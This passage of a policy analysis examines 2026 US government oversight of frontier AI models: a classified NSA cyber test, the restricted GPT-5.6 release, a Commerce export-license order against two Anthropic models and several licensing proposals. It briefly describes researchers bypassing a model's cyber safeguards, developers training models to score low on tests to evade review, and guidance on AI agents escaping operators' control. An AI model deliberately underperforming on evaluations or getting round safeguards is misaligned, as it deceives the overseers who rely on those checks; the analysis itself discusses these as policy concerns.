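Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could still sue under another law, but US courts generally review only agency decisions that have legal consequences, and this designation has hardly any.

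Heron, the hypothetical model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, is the kind of model this test ought to catch, but its developer could not find out in advance whether the NSA would designate it. The best public clue is a post by Sacks, who wrote that the framework applies "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". He did not say what the change is measured against. Heron might qualify if the NSA uses a fixed level of skill, but might not if it uses the best existing models, because Mythos had already reached its level. Sacks's post also doesn't bind the NSA.

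A classified threshold is still a rule in Kaplow's sense, but developers outside the program have to guess what it requires, much as they would under a vague standard.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. Before the government's classified test was due, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

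OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo is probably the better guide, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own employees. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also describes the companies as government-approved, and says OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer.

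On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). The public launch followed on July 9, thirteen days after the limited launch. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman describes a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

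The order gives the determination to the NSA Director, who does not appear in these accounts. Two White House offices that the order lists only for consultation made the request to OpenAI, and cabinet secretaries handled the talks. The NSA may well have supplied technical advice. But no official has published the evidence behind either the restriction or the clearance, so outsiders cannot tell whether a test result influenced either decision.

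OpenAI's evidence gave mixed support for caution. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its own "critical" level for cyber risk. It also conceded that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. An official could reasonably have asked for a slow start on that evidence, whether acting from caution or without a clear standard.

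Sacks's prediction about delays held up badly. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the limited launch, so the process took roughly six weeks. The framework didn't exist yet, and one early case may not be typical. Still, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) draws the fair lesson that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. She proposes letting developers release their models once the period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

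### Whether the review is already a license

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the program is voluntary "in name only". The liberal think tank's main evidence is that two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market on June 12, OpenAI agreed to a request that it publicly disliked.

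In practice, the review of GPT-5.6 came very close to licensing. OpenAI waited for permission, and it had just seen what could happen to a company in conflict with the government. But unlike a license applicant, it could have launched without permission and still complied with the order. It also had no refusal to challenge in court, because it had only received a request. An informal request can therefore be worse than a formal license requirement for a company that wants to contest the government's view.

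It is harder to show that the same pressure applies to every developer. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said in July it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. OpenAI also submitted Astra, its next major model, before releasing it in September. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman said the review wasn't mandatory and added, "But we of course did it." Leading laboratories clearly treat taking part as normal. No developer is publicly known to have refused, so nobody outside the government knows what the consequences would be.

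The choice of trusted partners may matter as much as the choice of models. By August about 100 organizations had access to restricted models, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for selecting them. If a bank gets a powerful flaw-finding model weeks before its competitors, it can repair its systems sooner. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that the government could use such choices against companies it is in conflict with. No public evidence shows that it has done so, but without published criteria or a list of partners, favoritism would be hard for an excluded company to prove or for an honest official to disprove.

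### A finished framework that stayed private

On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework had been completed by the deadline. The administration would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official replied that unclassified information is not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone.

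Staff briefed companies the next day. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that take part will get the details. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies had not seen details before the briefing. Both reports can be true if the final text differed from the draft.

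Semafor notes that a company without an invitation has to decide whether to join a program whose terms it can't read. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), critics of the secrecy say the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Heron's developer, a mid-sized company, could easily be left out, and might then learn of the review only when an official called.

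The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, used to publish reports on the models it reviewed. Soon after the order, officials told the center to pause those reports while agencies implemented it, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. Outsiders therefore lost their main official point of comparison when the classified test was introduced.

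The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what was still unknown, including which models are covered and whether companies may share them with allied governments. The government has not announced which models, if any, the NSA has designated. Even Astra's status is not public, although OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as critical.

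### Clayton's task force

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on October 4, Trump named Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he is well placed to influence how the NSA runs the test. But under the order, the NSA Director makes the determination, and Clayton's group will reportedly coordinate policy and make recommendations.

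The group has 120 days to report to the president, making the deadline early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's subjects include standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. It is also considering whether to require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton names incident reporting as a central priority. A reporting duty would give officials evidence about models whose developers had declined the review, though only after an incident.

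The administration's other instrument, the White House accord of September 29, applies to the companies that signed it, whatever their models can do. Task force members met the signatories on December 3 and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. These commitments are voluntary and do not change the classified threshold. Several bills in Congress would replace the framework with statutory duties.

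### Does the test need to be secret?

The administration has offered little public explanation beyond national security, which ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* gives as the reason for the pause in test reports. But there is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a public test shows adversaries which capabilities the NSA considers important and lets developers train their models to pass it.

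The concern about adversaries is a convincing reason to withhold the test questions. A demanding cyber test may use unpatched flaws or attack methods the NSA wants to keep secret. Detailed results could also show a foreign intelligence service which model is most worth stealing. A general description of the dangerous capability reveals much less. OpenAI, for example, said publicly that it had checked whether GPT-5.6 could produce a complete browser attack by itself. A foreign government would learn very little if the NSA published a similar criterion.

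Developers normally want high scores on a benchmark, but a developer hoping to avoid review wants a low one. It could train its model to fail the tested tasks while leaving the underlying skill largely intact. Keeping the questions secret makes this much harder. Hiding the pass mark as well adds less protection, because a developer that can't see the questions can reliably lower its score only by making the model worse at hacking, which the government should welcome.

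The secrecy is also selective, because officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Large laboratories are the most likely to receive them, and they have plenty of staff to work around a test. But a critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* observes that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so the engineers who train a model may not be allowed to know the threshold it might cross.

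De Mooy answers the case for secrecy with an example from export law. For decades, US export rules have set public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, while the government's methods of assessment have stayed classified. Companies have been able to work out their obligations without seeing how officials judged the danger. She suggests the same division for AI, with a public screen based on computation or capability, followed by classified tests.

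The comparison shows that public thresholds and secret assessments can coexist, but it fits AI imperfectly. An engineer chooses the length of an encryption key and can read it off the design, whereas a model's hacking ability is not set so directly, and its measured level depends on the tools and time the testers allow. A published capability threshold would therefore be less exact than a key length and would leave more doubtful cases. Companies can also evade published limits by designing products to fall just below them, as Nvidia did after the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022. No published export limit currently covers AI models themselves. The category that would have covered model weights depended on a Biden-era rule, which the Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review.

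De Mooy still has the better argument on the criteria. A developer would gain a lot from even an imprecise public statement, such as a list of the kinds of attack that trigger review, and the NSA would give up little. The screen would have to be based on capability, though, because the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss Heron.

Neither argument for secrecy justifies withholding the rest of the procedure. Publishing a deadline, a right to written reasons, a route of appeal and criteria for trusted partners would not reveal any test questions. The written reasons might need some redaction, as De Mooy accepts. The agencies involved can also discuss dangerous models publicly. On October 16, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls, including a definition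 of such an incident, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

A secret test also makes mistakes harder to find. A writer in Just Security calls the benchmark a sound basis for mandatory review because it can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That may be right, but outsiders currently can't check, and even a well-designed evaluation can miss some of a model's capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors while the government makes the final decision. The centers' staff already work in secure facilities, so they could check the test without publishing it. The centers don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do work under contract for the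 Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

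## The license requirement imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Unlike the NSA's designation, this was a license requirement in the strict sense, and ignoring it carried criminal and civil penalties. The department relied on its power over exports, although Anthropic's customers use the models over the internet and never receive a copy. It withdrew the requirement after 18 days.

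### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the government's version, as told by former White House adviser David Sacks, in which the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In its public statement on June 12, Anthropic did not mention such a request and said that the government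 had given it only verbal evidence.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the models to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick gave no reason. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit against the order.

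Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people. Heron's developer, with a few hundred business customers, might have been able to keep serving those that could prevent their foreign employees from using the model.

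### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on the following Monday, and talks continued almost daily. Lutnick then changed the requirement in two further letters:

| | June 12 | June 26 | June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | License needed for every foreign person | No license needed for approved organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | No license needed |
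| Fable 5 | License needed for every foreign person | No change | No license needed |
| Power that Lutnick kept | To decide when the requirement ends | To adjust its scope and change the list of organizations | To reimpose it |

An annex to the June 26 letter lists the approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the risk that the models would reach the wrong users) and that appropriate safeguards were in place.

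On June 30, he announced that the controls "are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again the next day. The withdrawal followed three commitments by Anthropic, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

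### How serious was the weakness?

The government's concern starts from a capability Anthropic acknowledges. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If users could generally get around those safeguards, anyone with a subscription would have a very powerful hacking tool. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration gave this fear as its reason for the license requirement. Sacks went further and described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

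Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. It had led Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter (Freifeld, 2026).

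If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the technique in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, which is a strong argument against an emergency recall. The tests don't show whether a more determined attacker could have extended the technique to reach the abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic says nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, but it expects that someone eventually will. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. The government has not published any tests that contradict them.

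The weakness in Fable's safeguards also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. Lutnick may have wanted to keep the underlying model away from foreigners altogether, but he released Mythos first, which suggests he trusted the selection of users more than the safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks harmful requests, and says it stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

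The center's verdict is known only from Anthropic's account. If that account is right, the verdict is awkward for the government, because the center praised the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick sent his first letter. Officials could still answer that strong safeguards can have one serious gap.

### How an is-informed letter works

The United States restricts the export of civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs this system through the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters can normally check published rules and lists to see whether they need a license. The bureau can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it a confidential "is-informed" letter that specifies the export. The requirement takes effect when the company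 is informed, so the bureau does not have to publish a draft rule and collect comments first.

The bureau had used these letters fairly regularly before 2026. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about sales to particular customers in China. Such letters often came before broader, public restrictions. The letter to Anthropic had a much larger scope because it covered every foreign person.

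The license requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, under the deemed-export rule. When someone in the United States releases controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an Indian engineer on a work visa studies controlled chip designs in a California office, her employer has exported the designs to India under this rule. U.S. permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so her employer would no longer need a license if she obtained a green card.

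Anthropic's foreign employees therefore came under the order too. Rozenshtein warned that this could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the weakness. Two weeks later, Lutnick's second letter exempted these employees.

### Is using a model an export?

The deemed-export rule fits an employee who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) much better than it fits a customer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a customer sends a prompt, receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

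Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the letter, also cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

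The government has two reasonable replies. One is that a foreign laboratory could train a copy of the model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But programmers can, with enough effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule.

The other reply is that the model's answers may themselves be technology. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. On this view, Anthropic exports technology whenever its model gives a foreigner the missing piece of such a tool. This is a better argument for controlling dangerous answers, but the order also covered harmless ones, such as a translation or a recipe. To justify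 a ban on all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the parties disputed.

### The two provisions in the letter

The first commentators had to guess at the order's legal basis. In a later reading, Mayer Brown confirmed two provisions: section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act as codified.

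Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries. The bureau's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela among these countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person in every country. It is hard to see how a risk from Russian military intelligence justifies requiring a license for a paralegal in Canada.

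Section 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is exactly what an is-informed letter does. However, under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, the power applies only to technology that the government has already identified as emerging or foundational and essential to national security. Several agencies must take part in the identification, and the public must have a chance to comment. The agencies must also consider how far the technology has developed abroad and whether controls would be effective. Anthropic's claim that a Chinese model could find the same flaws would have been relevant to both questions.

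Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether his department had followed this process. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asks for the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that an is-informed letter, unlike a license application, does not require review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about the letter, but that doesn't establish whether any agency had earlier identified models like these as emerging technology. If none had, section 4817 does not support the order.

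The section also bars the department from controlling anything protected by section 1702(b) of the same title, which exempts "informational materials" from certain economic sanctions. Section 4817 applies this exemption to controls imposed under that section, although the Harvard essay says export rules lack this limit on sanctions. Whether a chatbot's answers count as informational materials is unsettled.

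### What a court could review

A company can normally ask a US court to set aside an agency decision that the evidence doesn't support, but Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review. An older export law contained a similar exemption. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, concluded that the older exemption made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

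That phrase is slightly too strong, because a company can still argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. A Chinese textile company tried this after the department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American exporters need a license to supply. The department had concluded that the company used forced labor, which the company denied. The D.C. Circuit upheld a refusal to suspend the listing while the case continued (*Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, 2022). Moloney (2025) criticizes the limited judicial review of these listings and proposes that officials give listed companies reasons based on facts.

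Anthropic would have had a better argument than the textile company, because whether remote use is an export concerns the limits of the department's power. A judge could decide that without weighing secret evidence, but would be much less likely to rule on Anthropic's main complaint, that a narrow bypass did not justify a recall.

No court ruled on either question. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. On June 23, Legion, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped the case once the models were available again. A short restriction can therefore do considerable damage and end before any court examines it.

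A separate dispute gives some idea of what fuller review can reveal. In February and March 2026, the president and the defense secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. When Anthropic sued, the government had to submit the record behind that decision. The judge called the record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No court has seen the corresponding record for the export order.

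### An order without a threshold

Lutnick's order named two models, so it was clear that they were covered. But a company with a similar model could not tell which test, or what result on it, would lead the government to send it a similar letter. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Because is-informed letters are confidential, outsiders cannot be sure whether any other developer has received one.

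The speed of the order was useful if the danger was real. A government that had just learned of a working bypass to a powerful hacking tool could not sensibly have waited for a hearing like the one in the EU's AI Act. The emergency explains why the hearing didn't come first, but the department could still have restricted the models on Friday and given Anthropic written reasons and a formal hearing the following week.

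Anthropic then negotiated with the government, but it was in a poor position to refuse conditions because it had filed confidentially to go public only weeks earlier and had just lost its two best products. It promised, among other things, to give the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Other developers can decline the review under Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic now risks a new license requirement if officials decide that it has broken its promises. Kessler told the hearing that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

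The reversal after 18 days limited the damage, but it doesn't settle who was right. It is consistent with a real danger that the new filter removed, and equally with a minor problem that never justified the order. Outsiders would need several documents to judge:

- the government's technical assessment of the bypass
- the test results behind the praise for the safeguards
- the full terms of Anthropic's commitments
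- the criteria for approving organizations and for reimposing the requirement

The secrecy also allows suspicion about motives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in conflict with Anthropic, publicly welcomed the export order. No public evidence shows that the conflict caused the order, and Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the models' risks. With a published standard, the Commerce Department could have shown that it would treat a competitor's model the same way.

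Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already developed this position into a proposal.

### The general rule that came before

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department had issued a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It set country-by-country limits on chip exports and required a license to export the weights of certain advanced models, selected by training computation. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

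As with other compute thresholds, a company could check for itself whether the Diffusion Rule covered its model, and the same test applied to its competitors. The rule was narrower than the 2026 order in that it controlled weights but not ordinary use. Anthropic keeps its weights on servers it controls, so its foreign customers could have kept using Fable 5, and the rule would not have addressed the danger that worried officials in June. A compute threshold cannot identify weak safeguards, which researchers may discover only after release.

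As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features concern them, the bureau could publish those features under 0Y521, a holding category of its control list. All developers would then have the same description of what needs a license. Heron's developer could compare its model with that description before release instead of waiting for a letter.

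## Licensing proposals and what they leave to the regulator

Several organizations have drafted schemes that would replace one-off orders like Lutnick's with a standing procedure. A developer could check in advance whether it needs a license, apply for one and, in some versions, appeal a refusal. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record contains two clear cases, GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's pair of models, so "regularly" is an overstatement, but "unspecified" is a fair description of the criteria.

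Five licensing proposals are detailed enough to compare. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a research organization in Washington, published a complete model bill in April 2024. The campaign group ControlAI outlines three kinds of license in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes five risk tiers in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The other two are bills in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

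| | Trigger | Who may change it | Who decides a doubtful case | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP's 2024 bill | 10²⁴ FLOP at first, then capabilities | A new agency | The developer's own tests, then the agency | Appeal board, then the courts |
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ FLOP for training, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for facilities, any application of a licensed model | An expert board | The regulator | None described |
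| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality and intelligence, with a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP | An international agency, for the cap | National authorities | None described |
| Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary | The developer, until the government seeks a fine | No special provision |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, plus company size for most duties | A Commerce Department official, upwards only | The developer, until the government seeks a penalty | A hearing and a federal court, for emergency orders |

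### The Center for AI Policy's four tiers

CAIP's bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would create a federal agency whose head the president appoints and the Senate confirms. According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause commentary, the bill classes a system as "low-concern" if its final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, in which case its developer has no duties. A system at or above 10²⁴ FLOP is "medium-concern" unless it meets the criteria for a higher tier. The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold applies only "initially", and the agency can update the definitions.

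Permits begin at the "high-concern" tier, which is defined by capabilities and has no compute threshold. A system belongs there if at least one of its capabilities could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities are at or very near the frontier. The reasoning for the second criterion is that nobody yet fully understands the threats from such systems. The agency could therefore require a permit for an advanced model without identifying anything dangerous about it.

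The agency would have 12 months to define the fourth tier, "extremely high-concern", and 30 months to set the conditions for deployment. It would have to consider, for example, whether developers have mathematical proof that the system is aligned and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz doubts that any system powerful enough for this tier could pass today, so the tier would work as a ban. Congress would be leaving the agency to draw the line between a permit that is difficult to get and a ban.

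A medium-concern developer must register its training plan, including the maximum computation and the system's purpose, and then test the system every month. If the system scores 80 percent on any one of the specified benchmarks, it becomes high-concern without a decision by any official, and the developer must stop training and report it. However, the developer runs the tests and has a reason to want a low score. The bill makes deliberately sabotaging a benchmark a misdemeanor, which Mowshowitz considers too lenient.

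Heron used twelve times the initial threshold, so it would begin as medium-concern. If after four months it scores 82 percent on a listed benchmark for finding software flaws, its developer must stop training until it has a permit. If the list contains no such benchmark, Heron's mediocre scores on the other benchmarks do not trigger that requirement. An official could still rely on the general wording about "at least one capability", but would first have to learn about the skill from another source.

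The agency must review the high-concern thresholds by September 1 each year and correct any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz wants it to also ask whether the thresholds are still necessary. As written, the duty directs officials to look for dangerous systems that a threshold misses, but not for harmless systems that it catches.

### Permits, scores and appeals

High-concern developers need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of model weights, and deployment. A deployment permit covers one version of a model and one group of users. To offer Heron to the general public instead of a few hundred businesses, its developer would probably have to apply again, even though the model had not changed.

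Three randomly chosen "AI judges", who are human officials, decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. The judges have 60 days and can attach conditions or request revisions. They score the application against rubrics written by the agency, which cover topics such as evidence of alignment, plans for shutting the system down, and the danger of hacking or biological weapons. The bill does not set a passing score.

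The score also depends on the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz thinks the bill is thoughtful and supports most of its core ideas, but this criterion makes him uneasy. He reads it to mean that following the rules alone does not entitle a company to a permit, so officials could refuse newcomers or a company they dislike. Heron's mid-sized developer might score lower than OpenAI would with an identical model.

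He also offers the best defense of discretion. A company can satisfy the letter of a technical checklist while defeating its purpose, and a checklist that prevented this would have to be much stricter for everyone. This is a good reason to let officials judge who gets a license, but a weaker reason to leave open who needs one, because a company's reputation has no bearing on what its model can do.

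A refused applicant can go to an appeal board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to court. Mowshowitz objects that this gives companies several chances to win, even though approving a dangerous system is the more serious mistake. In comments he published, Jules Robins notes that the bill counters this by giving a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who is not cautious enough. None of the other four drafts provides a similar way to contest a failure to regulate.

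Courts would have less influence over the agency's definitions than over its permits. If the agency made a definition stricter, a court could weaken it only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Hardly anyone could produce the first kind of evidence when the risks are poorly understood, so the agency would make the final decision on most questions of scope.

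Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, calls the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he has read and says it avoids checks by Congress and the courts. One provision lets an urgent rule take effect before the usual waiting period for congressional review ends. Mowshowitz answers that Congress could still strike the rule down. Another provision lets the agency reissue a rule that Congress has rejected if the agency changes one important threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent. Mowshowitz concedes that this provision should be deleted, and he is right, because moving a threshold from 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would barely change which models it covers.

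Will Duffield of the Cato Institute calls the permit system an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning a government ban on speech before publication. Mowshowitz mostly dismisses this as what he would expect from Cato. Mark and Scher give a better answer, concluding that the First Amendment does not rule out regulation, but there is still a real risk that a court would strike down part of the system.

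### Open models and small developers

Open models would have particular difficulty getting a permit. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot trace users, monitor what they do, prevent harmful modifications or shut the model down. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model fails five of the eight considerations for deployment. Yet the bill forbids automatic refusals and directs officials to weigh the difficulty of recalling an open model against the benefits of transparent and collaborative development.

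Mowshowitz finds this evasive, because he cannot see how a high-concern model with published weights could pass. Supporters of open models generally do not accept that the danger is so great, and a scoring system cannot settle that disagreement. If legislators want to prohibit publishing weights above some level of capability, they should write that into the statute. Otherwise, a developer could spend years on an open model and learn only from the panel that the model never had a realistic chance of passing.

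The bill offers a fast track for harmless systems, with a form of less than two pages. Its examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. These categories are based on a system's intended use, but the danger comes from its capabilities. A company could train a very capable general model and present it as a recommendation engine. Robins adds that a powerful model trained for a narrow purpose may develop broad abilities anyway, because predicting supply and demand well, for instance, requires forecasting much of the world.

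CAIP's next version reduced the burden on small developers much more directly, by exempting those who spend less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). It would also exempt narrow AI with limited applications. Independent auditors would have to confirm that a covered system has adequate safeguards, and a federal office would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit.

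The difference in scope is large. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1 million, while $1 billion buys 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much. The new exemption would almost certainly exclude Heron's developer from the whole system. It addresses the complaint about small companies, but it would miss a cheap model with one dangerous skill.

Neither version is a bill before Congress. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a forum post from around when the first version was released, quotes a news report that the first version had no congressional sponsors. CAIP offers the second version as a text that legislators can borrow from.

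### ControlAI's three licenses

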